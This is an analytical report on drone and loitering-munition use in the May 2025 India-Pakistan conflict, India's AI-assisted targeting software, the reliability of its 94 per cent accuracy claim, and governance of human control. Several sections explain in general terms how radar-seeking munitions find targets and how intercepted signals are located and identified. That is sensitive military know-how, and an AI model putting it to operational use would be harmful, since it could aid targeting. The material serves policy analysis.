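Pakistan's figures for the first two days come to 78 drones launched and 77 stopped, a success rate of 99 per cent. But for the second wave, Pakistan gives the same figure, 48, for drones launched and drones shot down. The launch count probably includes only the drones its crews detected, so it would miss any that got through unseen.

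India's totals for drones shot down vary more. Officials said they had brought down "a number" of the 300 to 400 drones, and a spokesperson for India's Border Security Force later claimed 413 in Rajasthan state alone. The Diplomat calls that figure unrealistic and accepts only one wave of Pakistani drones, on 10 May, but NBR states as fact that Pakistan launched drones on the night of 7 May.

The evidence favours India's claim that the earlier attacks happened, but not its claim about their size. Clary found videos and eyewitness accounts of Indian guns and missiles firing on both nights, but no photographs of drone debris from either morning. Two unnamed Pakistani sources, quoted in an article carried by Pakistan Link, said Pakistan had relied on the Yiha-III, the Turkish Songar and its own Shahpar-II. They may have been referring to the final night's attack, which Pakistan admits. Nobody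 independent has published a count for either side.

Satellite images are of little help in assessing the damage from these drones because the warheads are small. A Harop's weighs about 16 kg, and Clary estimates that the Yiha-III's is at most a tenth the size of a BrahMos warhead. Either could wreck a radar antenna without leaving a mark visible in commercial satellite images. India's claims about Pakistani radars are therefore about as hard to check as Pakistan's claims about drone hits on Indian bases.

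### How a Harop finds its target

The Harop is a small propeller aircraft, 2.5 metres long with a 3-metre wingspan, that a crew launches from a canister. It can fly for more than six hours and has a range of 200 km. India had about 110 by 2019 and decided that year to buy 54 more, so the 30 that Pakistan says it faced on 8 May would have been nearly a fifth of that total.

A radar-seeking loitering munition can find a radar by picking up its pulses with several antennas. Small differences between the signals at each antenna show the direction they came from. An onboard computer compares the frequency and timing of the pulses with a stored list of enemy radars. If they match, the munition steers towards the source and dives. The radar's crew can defeat this by switching the radar off or placing a decoy transmitter nearby.

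The Harop also carries a camera, which lets it attack a silent radar or a target that never transmits. The camera sends video over a radio link to an operator, who selects a fixed or moving target and orders the attack. The operator can also call off the attack during the dive and send the aircraft back to circling. The manufacturer advertises this control method, which puts a human in the loop.

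In its autonomous mode, the Harop homes in on radar signals without an operator's approval. People still decide where it will search and which types of radar it can attack, but the weapon selects the specific radar and when to strike. This doesn't require machine learning. The Harop was developed from the older Harpy, whose standard version works only in this mode and has no camera or operator to approve a strike.

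India has not said which mode it used. The Press Information Bureau wrote that loitering munitions were used "to devastating effect, each finding and destroying high-value targets", which could describe either mode. SSPC (2025), an Indian research group, noted that official sources had not confirmed which systems took part. But several accounts name the Harpy, and Clary reports debris consistent with both Israeli types. If those identifications are right, India probably used an autonomous weapon, based on technology that predates the current wave of AI, against Pakistani radars on 8 May.

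Operators could have supervised at least the Harop attacks near the border. The curve of the earth limits the range of a radio link. A ground station with a 20-metre mast can reach a Harop 200 km away only while the munition is above about 2,000 metres, so without a relay aircraft the operator would lose contact early in the dive. Lahore is about 25 km from India, so a station 25 km behind the border could have kept the link until the Harop was about 60 metres above the ground. However, Pakistani jamming may have cut some links, and India hasn't published what its Harops do when that happens.

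### Nagastra-1 and Pakistan's Turkish-made drones

The Nagastra-1 is a much smaller Indian-made loitering munition that a soldier can carry in a backpack. The Diplomat lists it among the weapons India used, though SSPC treats its use as speculation. Its manufacturer, Solar Industries, says it has a 1 kg warhead and a range of 15 km under an operator's control or 30 km in what it calls autonomous mode. "Autonomous" here seems to mean that the munition flies to preset coordinates, not that it chooses a target. If the operator sees no suitable target, it can land by parachute and be reused.

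| Weapon | Used by | What it is | How it selects a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | India (reported) | Loitering munition for attacking radars | Matches radar signals without an operator |
| Harop | India (reported) | Loitering munition with a 16 kg warhead | Operator with a camera, or radar signals |
| Nagastra-1 | India (unconfirmed) | Backpack loitering munition with a 1 kg warhead | Operator, or preset coordinates |
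| Yiha-III | Pakistan | Fixed-wing one-way attack drone | No reliable details published |
| Songar | Pakistan | Multi-rotor drone with a gun or grenades | Remote operator |

India's preliminary finding was that the debris from the night of 8–9 May came from Songar drones, but the Songar is a poor match for the attack India described. It works within about 10 km of its operator, so it could harass a border post but could not reach most air bases from Pakistani soil. Indian press reports that Clary cites are more plausible. They describe mostly crude, cheap drones, with a few surveillance and attack models among them.

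Pakistan also has larger drones that return to base after a mission. The defence analyst Ejaz Haider said in the BBC article *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* that Pakistan's fleet has more than a thousand drones, including the Chinese CH-4 and the Turkish Akinci. Remote crews fly these aircraft and choose their targets. Published accounts do not establish that any drone used by either side in May 2025 relied on machine learning to decide what to attack.

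### Do drones lower the threshold for war?

Jahara Matisek of the US Naval War College told DroneXL (2025) that drones "lower the political and operational threshold for action". A government that sends a drone puts no pilot at risk and can deny having sent it. Losing the drone may also cost little, though this is truer of a quadcopter than of a Harop, as India paid about $100 million for its first batch of Harops. A leader who would hesitate to order an air raid may therefore approve a drone strike, and may do so more often.

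Some analysts argue that drones limit escalation by giving leaders an option short of an air raid or a missile strike. The Diplomat argues that drones are less deadly than missiles and easier to intercept, and so pose less risk of escalation. Joshua White, in Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025), places them in a "murky middle ground" between artillery, which the two armies often exchange in Kashmir, and ballistic missiles. He observed that neither military reacted to the night-time drones with extreme alarm. Drones also carry no pilot who could be captured. When Pakistan captured an Indian pilot in the 2019 crisis, India reportedly threatened missile strikes if he was harmed.

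The start of the conflict is little evidence that drones made war easier to begin. India opened with cruise missiles, glide bombs and artillery, and had used soldiers and crewed aircraft in its 2016 and 2019 raids. Its leaders were under pressure to retaliate for the Pahalgam killings, and would almost certainly have struck in May 2025 without drones.

Drones probably made it easier for both sides to keep fighting. Clary notes that the fighting could have ended on 7 May, with India having hit its targets and Pakistan having shot down Indian jets. India's crewed aircraft were grounded, so without loitering munitions it would have had to choose on 8 May between pausing, risking more pilots and firing missiles at military targets. If Pakistan attacked on the night of 7–8 May, as the evidence suggests, drones gave its leaders another way to respond too. Without drones, a pause might have held,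 or the two sides might have moved to missiles sooner. Nobody outside the two governments knows which their leaders would have chosen.

The drone exchange remained a middle ground for about two days. Air Marshal Bharti, India's director-general of air operations, later said that "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones had persuaded India's leaders to "strike where it would hurt", which meant air bases. On 9 May Pakistan's military spokesman said that India "should take a hit" for the damage it had done. Each side cited the other's earlier attacks, including those by drones, as a reason to escalate. These statements are partly self-justification, and Pakistan was also answering the missile strikes of 7 May. Still, the drone exchange was not keeping the conflict stable. American officials already saw a high probability of "dramatic escalation" on the evening of 9 May, before the large missile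 strikes began.

The weapons' deniability did more harm than their low cost. India presented its attack on the radars as a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Because Pakistan had denied attacking, its public saw fresh Indian aggression, and its military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who believed India's account had reason to think the reply was excessive, because India's drones reached Karachi and Lahore, the country's two largest cities, while India had reported attacks on much smaller places. A limited exchange depends on both sides agreeing which attacks are replies to which, and Pakistan's denial made that impossible.

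### Why the choice of radars mattered

India took a greater risk by attacking air defences than by using drones to do it. According to Dawn's article, armed forces traditionally save the suppression of air defences for full-scale war, because it clears the way for aircraft and missiles. White likewise warns that an attack on a radar can look like the first stage of a larger attack. Two days later, India followed the drones with missile strikes on air bases. A Pakistani planner who feared such strikes on 8 May would therefore have been right, though this doesn't prove that India had already planned them.

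India's drone campaign destroyed few radars. India claims two successes, and Pakistan counted 78 drones, or 39 for each success. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* calls the ratio almost negligible. But drones can also weaken air defences by forcing crews to switch off their radars while the threat lasts. Clary thinks this may have happened before 10 May. A Swiss study reported by The Wire concluded that India had gained clear air superiority over a significant part of Pakistan's airspace by the end of the conflict. Missiles, decoys and jamming also contributed, so the drones' share of that result is uncertain.

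Losing radar coverage also carries a nuclear risk. Pakistani officers had several minutes of tracking data to help them judge the stray BrahMos missile in 2022. If their radars had been damaged or switched off, they would have had less data and more reason to assume the worst.

A drone flying deep into Pakistan at least leaves more time for that judgement. At its top speed of 417 km/h, a Harop needs 29 minutes to fly 200 km, while a BrahMos takes about four. Targets near the border get less time, and a Harop could reach Lahore in under four minutes. Leaders also need an accurate description of the attack to know how much time they have. White noted that both governments used "missile" and "drone" loosely during the crisis, so a leader who heard only that missiles were coming might not have known there was half an hour to think.

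### Swarms, misattribution and armed groups

No published evidence shows that either side used drone swarms in the strict sense in May 2025, although BASIC and Ahmad both write of swarm tactics. Drones in a true swarm share data and divide up targets among themselves, and the rest adjust when one is lost. By India's figures, Pakistan sent an average of 8 to 11 drones to each of the 36 places. By Pakistan's, India sent an average of about three Harops to each site on 8 May. These scattered raids mainly occupied radar crews and used up ammunition. A true swarm would be harder to keep under human control, since one operator cannot watch ten video feeds and approve ten attacks within the same minute.

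Drones are also hard to trace. Debris from a Turkish airframe or a commercial quadcopter identifies the manufacturer but not who launched it. Basrur noted that sightings over Barmer and Amritsar after the ceasefire caused fresh concern in India. A sighting alone doesn't identify who is flying the drone or who ordered the flight.

Armed groups already use drones as weapons. In June 2021 two small drones dropped explosives on the Indian air force station at Jammu and injured two people. Indian officials suspected Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan. The Pakistani Taliban, who fight the Pakistani state, have used quadcopters to drop explosives on security posts in the country's north-west. After the 2025 conflict India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said India would no longer distinguish between those who plan terrorist attacks and the governments that sponsor them. Under that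 policy, a few people with a commercial drone could cause a war between India and Pakistan, and Pakistan would have little time to show that it had not sent them.

### Purchases and tests since 2025

India has kept buying loitering munitions, including an improved Nagastra-1, and its government wants more autonomy in them. In a paper issued four days after the ceasefire, the Press Information Bureau said that the future lay in "autonomous drones with AI-driven decision-making" and that India was already preparing for it. The bureau did not say which decisions it meant.

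NewSpace Research and Technologies, a company in Bengaluru, is developing the Sheshnaag-150, a long-range attack drone designed to fly in swarms. Indian press reports give it a range of more than 1,000 km, at least five hours in the air and a warhead of 25 to 40 kg. With that range it could reach almost any part of Pakistan from Indian soil. A direct radio link from the ground to a drone flying at 5,000 metres reaches only about 300 km. Beyond that, an operator would need satellites or relay aircraft to approve the final attack. Without them, the drone could still fly to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles do, but it would have to select mobile targets itself.

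Drones may play a smaller role at the start of the next conflict. The Australian Institute of International Affairs expects the poor results of loitering munitions to push both countries towards long-range anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar signals as the Harpy does but fly several times faster. At two and a half times the speed of sound, such a missile would cover 100 km in a little over two minutes, while a Harop would take 14. These missiles are usually launched from aircraft, so aircrews would again be at risk from the first hour, and the radar operators under attack would have far less time to work out what was coming.

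## India's AI-assisted targeting in Operation Sindoor

On 6 October 2025, five months after the ceasefire, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni told reporters in New Delhi that AI had helped the Indian army find targets in Pakistan. Sahni had run the army's information systems during the conflict, and almost everything public about these tools comes from his briefing. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports that AI supplied the coordinates of threats with a "human in the loop". By this account, the army was using decision support, not an autonomous weapon, but no independent source has published a confirmation.

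### What the software did

The army used 23 applications to build a single picture of operations, intelligence and logistics, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). AI merged reports from different sensors, and small language models, compact versions of the software behind chatbots, helped sort and analyse the material. Staff also used AI to review the previous three hours of fighting and to draw heat maps, which a joint control centre used to set priorities.

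The most important application for targeting was the Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System (ECAS), which works on intercepted signals. Its job was to identify and prioritise critical threats, according to The Statesman. Sahni said the army had trained its model on about 26 years of data collected by Indian agencies and armed services. News Arena India's *Domestic AI platforms used during Operation Sindoor* (2025) reports that all the intelligence agencies used the application and that the army modified it "in record time" during the operation.

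A second system, Trinetra, gave commanders at several levels a shared map. It drew on Project Sanjay, a battlefield surveillance network that the defence minister launched in January 2025. Sanjay collects reports from ground and airborne sensors, checks them, removes duplicates and sends the result to senior headquarters and the army's decision-support system, according to a ministry text on Rajnath Singh's website. The network was probably incomplete in May. The army planned to install it in three phases between March and October 2025, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *SANJAY Surveillance System*, a coaching firm's summary of the official announcement. But Business Standard's *AI in the Box* (2025) reports that troops used Sanjay on the western border, where it processed data on the spot instead of on distant servers.

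The fourth tool, Anuman, forecast the weather for the artillery. A long-range shell can spend more than a minute in the air, so gunners need to know the wind along its path as well as at the gun. The army built Anuman with the India Meteorological Department, and it covered an area up to 200 km from the border, according to News Nation's *AI effectiveness showcased during Operating Sindoor, force integrating core functions with AI*. ThePrint reports that it forecast 48 hours ahead, while Rediff reports 72.

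Some later writers have claimed more than Sahni did. An article in South Asian Voices says that AI targeting was used in direct strikes on major cities and military installations, whereas Sahni's examples were a gun or a missile unit near the border. The nine sites that India hit on 7 May were fixed, and India had nearly two weeks to study them. Air bases are also fixed and appear on commercial maps. Software might have helped planners choose which hangar to hit, but a system that follows radio emissions adds most when the target moves. ECAS therefore probably mattered more to the artillery fighting, and perhaps to the attacks on air-defence radars, than to the air-base strikes that caused the greatest nuclear alarm.

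### From an intercepted signal to a commander's decision

A Pakistani air-defence radar might be some 50 km from the nearest Indian receiver. Indian sources document some of the steps between the radar's first pulse and an order to fire, but the others are inferred.

A radar can be detected when it transmits. DRDO, the Indian government's defence research organisation, describes a network of 25 fixed and four mobile stations that intercept radio communications. Another DRDO design, the Ground-Based Mobile Electronic System, also detects radar signals. The army ordered five of these systems in May 2026 for ₹1,476 crore (about $180 million), according to The Week's *Huge electronic warfare upgrade* (2026). India therefore has the means to intercept such signals, but no published source identifies which receivers supplied data to ECAS in May 2025.

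A single receiver can measure only the direction of a signal. Two or more receivers in different places can locate the transmitter approximately by triangulation, because their bearings cross near it. DRDO lists triangulation among the mobile system's functions. If a bearing is wrong by one degree, it passes almost 900 metres from a radar 50 km away. That is accurate enough to direct a drone's search, but much too inaccurate to aim an artillery shell.

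A radar can be identified by measurable features of its signal. CLAWS, an Indian army think tank, lists features including frequency, the length of each pulse, the number of pulses per second and the speed at which the antenna turns. Many of these depend on the radar's purpose. If a simple radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, only echoes from within 150 km can return before the next pulse leaves, so it is unlikely to be a long-range warning radar. Smaller differences can distinguish two radars of the same type. Sahni said the archive held these signatures together with each system's past movements and the unit it belonged to. ECAS could then compare a new signal with the archive and suggest, for example, that a particular regiment's radar had moved to a new valley. The army has not published how the model matches signals.

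A gun has no such signature, so the software presumably locates it from the radios and radars of the unit around it, or from overhead images. Inferring a gun's position from its unit's radio is less certain than locating a transmitting radar.

The commander saw live feeds from drones, radars and satellites on a single screen, according to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*. It is not known whether the army required an analyst to find the radar in a drone's video before anyone fired at it, though such a check would make sense. When a reporter asked whether AI had located infantry, Sahni cited "reasonably assured models", satellite tracking and live feeds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says*. His reported answer did not cover what happened when the model's output conflicted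 with the video.

**Ranking and decision.** Sanjay and Trinetra would put the radar on the shared map, and ECAS would give it a priority. Officials have described both functions, but not the criteria for the ranking. Software might rank a target highly because it threatens Indian troops, because the model assigns it a high confidence score, or because it will soon move, and each criterion would produce a different ranking. An officer then decides, but nobody has published that officer's rank, how long the decision took, or whether the screen showed the evidence behind the recommendation.

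If the answer was yes, Anuman would supply the wind data and the guns would fire. Sahni said the applications also supported damage assessment. In January 2026 the army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, said this chain from sensor to shooter had worked and had let the army hit "the target in the right place" (Bhattacharjya, 2026, *The future in the present*), but he gave no timings.

### The claim of 94 per cent accuracy

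Press reports differ on what the briefing's best-known figure, 94 per cent, measures. In ThePrint's account, it is how accurately modelling and live feeds could pinpoint where a gun or missile unit "would be located". Rediff gives "over 90 per cent", straight after a remark about tracking sensors, their signatures and their units. The Tribune gives "more than 94 per cent" for locating targets and "enabling targeting". The headline of a second version of its report, *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, applies the figure to hitting targets, but the text still applies it to locating them. The description of the 26 years of data has also changed in the retelling, and Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) calls them weather records.

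The figure could be the share of real launchers that the system found, the share of its reported launchers that were real, the share of signals it matched to the right unit, or the share of shells that landed on target. A claim about location also needs a margin of error, because a system that is right to within a kilometre may be useless to a gunner. The army appears not to have published which measure it used, how many objects were in the sample or how it checked the results. An Indian research group, the Council for Strategic and Defence Research, wrote in February 2026 that performance metrics for such projects remain classified, according to Financial Express.

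The same system can look excellent or poor depending on how its accuracy is measured. Suppose Indian sensors pick out 1,000 objects that might be missile launchers, and 50 of them are. The software flags 94 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 6 per cent of the other objects. It therefore finds 47 launchers, misses three and flags 57 objects that are not launchers. Only 45 per cent of its flags are correct, so if an officer struck every flagged object, more than half the strikes would hit something other than a launcher.

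An official could still truthfully call this system 94 per cent accurate, because it labels 940 of the 1,000 objects correctly. But a useless program that labelled none of the objects as launchers would be right about 950 of them, making it 95 per cent accurate.

As with false alarms in air defence, the problem arises because real targets are rare, meaning their base rate is low. The table shows the same example under other conditions.

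| Objects in the search | Launchers found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 launchers, 950 other objects | 47 | 57 | 45% |
| 500 launchers, 500 other objects | 470 | 30 | 94% |
| 50 launchers, 950 other objects, 100 convincing decoys | 47 | 151 | 24% |
| 50 launchers, half of them now missed, 950 other objects | 25 | 57 | 30% |

The first two rows show why the army's sample matters. If it tested ECAS on a list in which half the objects were known Pakistani equipment, a score of 94 per cent would be a poor guide to the software's accuracy across a whole border district full of lorries, farm machinery and civilian radio masts. For 94 per cent of the flags to be right in the first row, the software could wrongly flag only three of the 950 other objects, or about 0.3 per cent.

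A second sensor can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a drone films each of the 104 flagged objects, and the analysts who watch the video have the same error rates as the software but make their mistakes independently. They would confirm about 44 of the 47 launchers and only three or four of the 57 false alarms, so about 93 per cent of the confirmed targets would be real. Sahni described combined feeds, so the figure could plausibly have come from a check like this. But the calculation assumes independent errors, and automation bias can undermine that assumption, because an analyst who already knows that the software has marked a lorry as a launcher is more likely to see a launcher.

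Decoys can fool both the software and the check. If Pakistan adds 100 decoys good enough for the software to flag 94 of them, as in the third row, more than three quarters of the flags are wrong, even though the software is no worse than before. A decoy that only transmits will fool ECAS but not a drone's camera, while one that also has a realistic body may fool both. Pakistani crews set up decoy radars during the Harop attacks of May 2025.

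The harm from a change in deployment is harder to notice. The archive records where Pakistani units have gone in past years, mostly in peacetime and on exercises. In a war, a unit may move to new ground, borrow another unit's radios or stay silent. Live interception corrects the archive when a unit transmits, but the model can only estimate a silent unit's position from its past behaviour. In the last row of the table, half the launchers escape detection for this reason. Tests of the software on archived data would still give a figure of 94 per cent. Pakistan also has more reason to change its habits now that Sahni has told reporters what the archive contains.

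South Asian Voices raised a related danger in April 2026. Rocket, artillery and missile units can have similar signatures, so software might label a launcher with a possible nuclear role as ordinary artillery. India would then think it was attacking artillery, while Pakistan might see the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

### The institutions and the money

The Indian government began to organise this work seven years before the conflict. It set up a task force on military AI in February 2018, and the task force reported that June, according to Manoj Joshi of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. In February 2019 the Ministry of Defence acted on the report with an order, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019), which created two bodies.

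The Defence AI Council, chaired by the defence minister, sets direction. Its members include the three service chiefs and the head of DRDO. The order requires it to meet twice a year, promote the adoption of AI and review whether its use is ethical and safe. The Defence AI Project Agency, under the ministry's secretary for defence production, does the detailed work, such as setting technical standards, ranking projects and checking that they finish on time. The order does not explicitly require either body to measure a targeting system's error rate, and both are responsible for speeding up the technology they review. In his briefing, Sahni mentioned plans for another body, the Defence AI Governance Council, to hold military AI to ethical, legal and operational standards.

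The order also required the army, navy and air force to set aside ₹100 crore each per year for five years, and promised the agency another ₹100 crore a year, for an annual total of ₹400 crore (about $48 million). The five years would have ended in about 2024, but the Council for Strategic and Defence Research still used the same annual total in 2026. Neither the order nor later summaries show how much of the allocated money the services spent. A government reply to parliament in August 2022, the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology*, said that state-owned defence companies had finished 40 of 70 planned AI projects, but not how many had reached troops.

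The ₹400 crore dedicated to AI is very little for a military of this size. It is about 0.05 per cent of the 2026–27 defence budget, which an Indian parliamentary committee puts at about ₹7.85 lakh crore (₹7.85 trillion). Bhattacharjya compares India's allocation with estimates of at least $2–3 billion a year for China and some $13 billion for the United States, but warns that figures vary.

The comparison understates India's effort, because much of the cost of AI-assisted targeting is budgeted under other headings. Sanjay alone cost ₹2,400 crore, according to DefenseMirror's *Indian Army, Bharat Electronics Launch Indigenously Developed Battlefield Surveillance System* (2025). That equals six years of the AI allocation. In October 2025 the defence ministry's procurement council approved ₹5,150 crore to upgrade an electronic warfare system, The Tribune reports. The accuracy of a model like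 ECAS is limited by the quality of the signals it receives, so these purchases may improve it more than money labelled "AI".

### Plans announced in 2026

Indian officers describe a programme that is far from finished. Sahni promised a military language model within about six months of the briefing. In January 2026 Lieutenant General Harsh Chhibber, who now holds Sahni's old post, told Bhattacharjya that the model was still in development. Chhibber also said that the army was still digitising paper records and separate databases, and that large-scale tools for predicting operational outcomes were not ready. These statements count against the idea that the army already had one mature system that could foresee the battle, but the 94 per cent claim could still be true, since ECAS could work well on its own archive of signals.

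In *AI is reshaping warfare*, a July 2026 opinion article in The Indian Express, a retired lieutenant general who headed the army's training command urged India to "urgently develop" a data platform like Ukraine's Delta, which merges many sources into one stream and passes targets to drones. The appeal also suggests that the 23 applications did not already do this. So does the army's own plan for a unified AI platform, which The Statesman says will replace "fragmented systems".

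Several of the new plans rely on private companies. In April 2026 the defence ministry was in talks with the Bengaluru AI company Sarvam and other start-ups about a ₹300 crore centre for military AI, according to Business Today. By October Sarvam had signed a memorandum with the headquarters that coordinates the three services. Das's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* reports that the agreement covers decision support, target acquisition and data fusion, with people keeping oversight of operational decisions. Indian Defense News' *India To Build Indigenous Military AI Layer As Defence Pushes Missile Production* (2026) reports that Defence Secretary Rajesh Kumar Singh said the same month that India needed its own military "AI layer" because the data was too sensitive and the technology too critical to leave to foreign companies.

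In *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, Mohan, a retired air vice marshal, complains that the services build AI separately and that normal procurement takes five to seven years. A common set of models could help, but it would also spread the same mistakes across the services. If the army and air force each check a target with software from the same company, trained on the same archive, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The unified platform is meant to let the army deploy validated AI within 24 hours. That would help the army keep up with changes in Pakistani deployment, but it would leave little time to find out whether an update had raised the error rate.

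### Faster targeting and political judgement

Critics worry more about the software's speed than its mistakes. South Asian Voices writes that in a crisis, a government is expected to detect an event, verify who was responsible and deliberate before it acts. If software finds targets in minutes, officers may press for a decision before the targets move, and deliberation is the easiest step to shorten. Asia Times makes the same argument, citing the 2026 American and Israeli war with Iran, in which AI-assisted planning shortened the time available to stop escalation. Foreign Policy In Focus adds that a fast machine's conclusions are harder to question under pressure.

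The counterargument is that better information lets a government do less damage. The Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025) argues that India lacked long-range precision weapons, and the means to use them well, after the attacks of 2001 and 2008 and as late as 2019. By 2025 it had both and could hit chosen buildings without sending an army across the border. The article credits clear objectives for the campaign's limited scale and says India needed fewer than fifty weapons to meet them, a figure that almost certainly excludes the artillery fire in Kashmir. Sareen (2025), in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, goes further, crediting Indian AI with minimising casualties and preventing uncontrolled escalation. That claim is hard to accept as stated, because accurate missiles and American diplomacy could also explain the outcome, and India's strikes widened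 from nine sites on 7 May to major air bases three days later.

The effect of targeting software depends heavily on the size of the campaign. With fifty weapons, staff can examine every target for hours, so software that saves ten minutes changes little. The American campaign against Iran struck 2,000 targets in its first four days, or about 21 an hour. According to South Asian Voices, the earlier campaign against the Islamic State took around six months to reach that scale. On the most generous reading of India's figure, 94 per cent of the reported targets are real. Fifty strikes would then include three mistakes and 2,000 would include 120, and staff in the larger campaign would have far less time to catch each one.

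The first days of Sindoor give the critics little support, because Indian leaders spent almost two weeks deciding to strike and faster target-finding could not have deprived them of time to think. They made later decisions daily, and the public record does not show whether AI sped up any of them. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that Pakistan now decides faster and that India must match its pace or lose the initiative. If Indian leaders accept that advice, they will have a reason to use the minutes that software saves to act sooner rather than to check.

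Precision may also lead to more strikes, a risk its defenders tend to leave out. General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, said in August 2025 that governments were more inclined to use force because precise strikes do little collateral damage and so make war cheaper. Precise weapons can also still kill civilians when planners are wrong about the target. In 2026, an American missile killed nearly 170 civilians at a school in Minab, Iran, reportedly because planners relied on outdated data.

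Speed and judgement conflict most over mobile targets, the kind for which Sahni advertised the system. Unlike a building, a missile launcher may leave within minutes, before the cabinet can meet, so ministers who want a say have to give their instructions beforehand. They could, for instance, let officers attack guns near the border on their own authority but require top-level approval for attacks on any missile unit that might have a nuclear role. Mohan calls for rules of this sort, with two separate human approvals for every target that AI recommends and a list of targets that no officer may attack on a machine's recommendation alone. Neither Sahni nor the ministry has said whether Indian officers had such a list in May 2025.

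## India's trustworthy AI framework and human control of targeting

The Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework, which India presents abroad as its safeguard for military AI, is a standard for software. It is not a rule for officers, such as a list of targets they may not attack on a machine's recommendation. General Anil Chauhan, then chief of defence staff, and Samir Kamat, DRDO's chairman, launched the framework on 17 October 2024, about seven months before the conflict with Pakistan. India promoted it at an event in Geneva on 15 June 2026, and India's ambassador told a UN meeting the same day that it could inform wider international talks, NDTV reported.

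### What the framework contains

The framework has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Each principle has criteria for judging a system, and separate guidelines list measures developers should take to meet them, according to the launch announcement in Orissa Diary's *Ministry of Defence Unveils Framework for Integrating Trustworthy AI*. A senior DRDO official described the assessment as "risk-based", which normally means that more dangerous uses get stricter checks.

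The framework's text does not appear to be public. In May 2026, DRDO's *Acts and Policies* page listed four documents, on technology transfer, patents, intellectual property and refunds. Without the criteria, nobody outside the government can tell what score a targeting system needs or whether any system has failed.

The principles suggest what a serious assessment of ECAS, the army's signals-analysis software, would involve. To judge reliability, evaluators could measure false alarms on recordings the developers had never seen, with decoys and jamming added. To test security, they could try to slip false signals into the archive the model learns from. For transparency, they could check whether an officer can see which intercepts led the software to mark a radar. Fairness is harder to apply to targeting. In civilian life, it usually means that a program should not treat one group of people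 worse than another. In targeting, it might mean that the software doesn't mistake civilian lorries for launchers more often in one district than in another. Privacy would matter most for intercepted phone calls.

The five principles do not include human control. A target-ranking program could pass every test above and still be given to an officer who has ten seconds to approve each strike.

The launch announcement says that the framework is for "developers & evaluators" but does not identify the evaluators. DRDO's Scientific Analysis Group wrote the framework, and DRDO promised to play a key role in implementing it. DRDO also develops military AI, including software for controlling artillery fire, so it could end up evaluating its own systems unless the evaluators are independent. The Defence AI Council would be a natural alternative because the ministry ordered it in 2019 to review whether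 military AI is ethical and safe, but none of India's public statements assigns it to evaluate systems under the framework.

There is also no sign that the framework binds anyone. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from an Indian air-power think tank, finds that the country's defence AI governance "lacks explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms". It relies on each organisation's internal practices, with no legal penalties for ignoring them. India could change this without new legislation by refusing to buy any system that had not passed an assessment. A chapter of its procurement rules already covers AI projects, but Gowri does not report that it requires an assessment.

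Official descriptions of the framework's progress have also been inconsistent. The Government of India's *UNSG Submission*, an undated paper for a 2025 UN report, said that India "is developing" the framework, although it had been launched in 2024. *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (George, 2025), a statement by a senior Indian diplomat, said in September 2025 that India "has developed" it. IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* reported that an Indian delegate used the same words at the UN in October 2026. None of these statements named a system that anyone had assessed.

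### Who decides and who answers for the decision

Indian officials have instead addressed human control in speeches. In autumn 2026 the new chief of defence staff, General N. S. Raja Subramani, said that "the decision has to be made by the commander", according to Financial Express. At the Geneva meeting in June, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh said that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines". News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India’s commitment to responsible use* (2026) reported that Misri had said in February that nuclear decisions would remain under human control.

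An army can satisfy both Subramani's statement on who decides and Singh's on who takes the blame, yet still leave its officers with little control, because it can hold them responsible for approving targets they had no means of checking. Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, the army's deputy chief for information systems, raised the opposite problem in February 2026. He said that if a machine recommends a strike "with 90% accuracy" and the strike is a mistake, the commander gains a "moral buffer" by pointing to the machine.

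In The Indian Express' *India must institutionalise human control over AI systems for military use*, Shinghal called for human control "not as a slogan but as law", with a clear division between tasks that AI may assist, decisions on which it may advise, and decisions that only people may make. D. P. K. Pillay, a retired colonel, asked for much the same in Hindustan Times' *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion article on lethal autonomous weapon systems. Their calls suggest that the armed forces have no such division in force, though a classified one may exist.

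Other Indian documents allow for less human involvement over time. Gowri expects military AI to begin with a person in the loop, move to a person on the loop as accuracy improves, and then run with nobody in the loop. The headquarters that coordinates the three services has written its own AI policy. Bose reviews it in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* as a framework for adopting the technology. According to a press account, *Amid Iran war, what is Indian Armed Forces’ roadmap for the future*, the policy treats lethal autonomous weapons as a core capability, to be used with "appropriate human intervention". If the account is accurate, the policy is hard to reconcile with Subramani's rule, unless a commander who switches on a weapon for several hours counts as having decided on each target it attacks.

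### What an officer needs in order to control a decision

An officer who approves targets needs enough time to check them. Pradhan (2026), writing about the war in Iran for an Indian defence institute, observes that very short decision cycles leave "little room for the human operator to cross-verify".

Time to review a target is of little use without independent information, such as drone video to check against an intercepted signal. Some facts, such as the nuclear headquarters' proximity to Nur Khan air base, may not appear in any of the army's feeds.

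The officer also has to understand how the system fails. An officer can learn little from a score of 90 per cent unless somebody has tested the software in similar conditions. Shinghal warned that programs trained on clear satellite images in a laboratory could fail on real battlefield images. An officer who knows that a program does badly in dust, or after Pakistani units have moved, can decide which recommendations to doubt.

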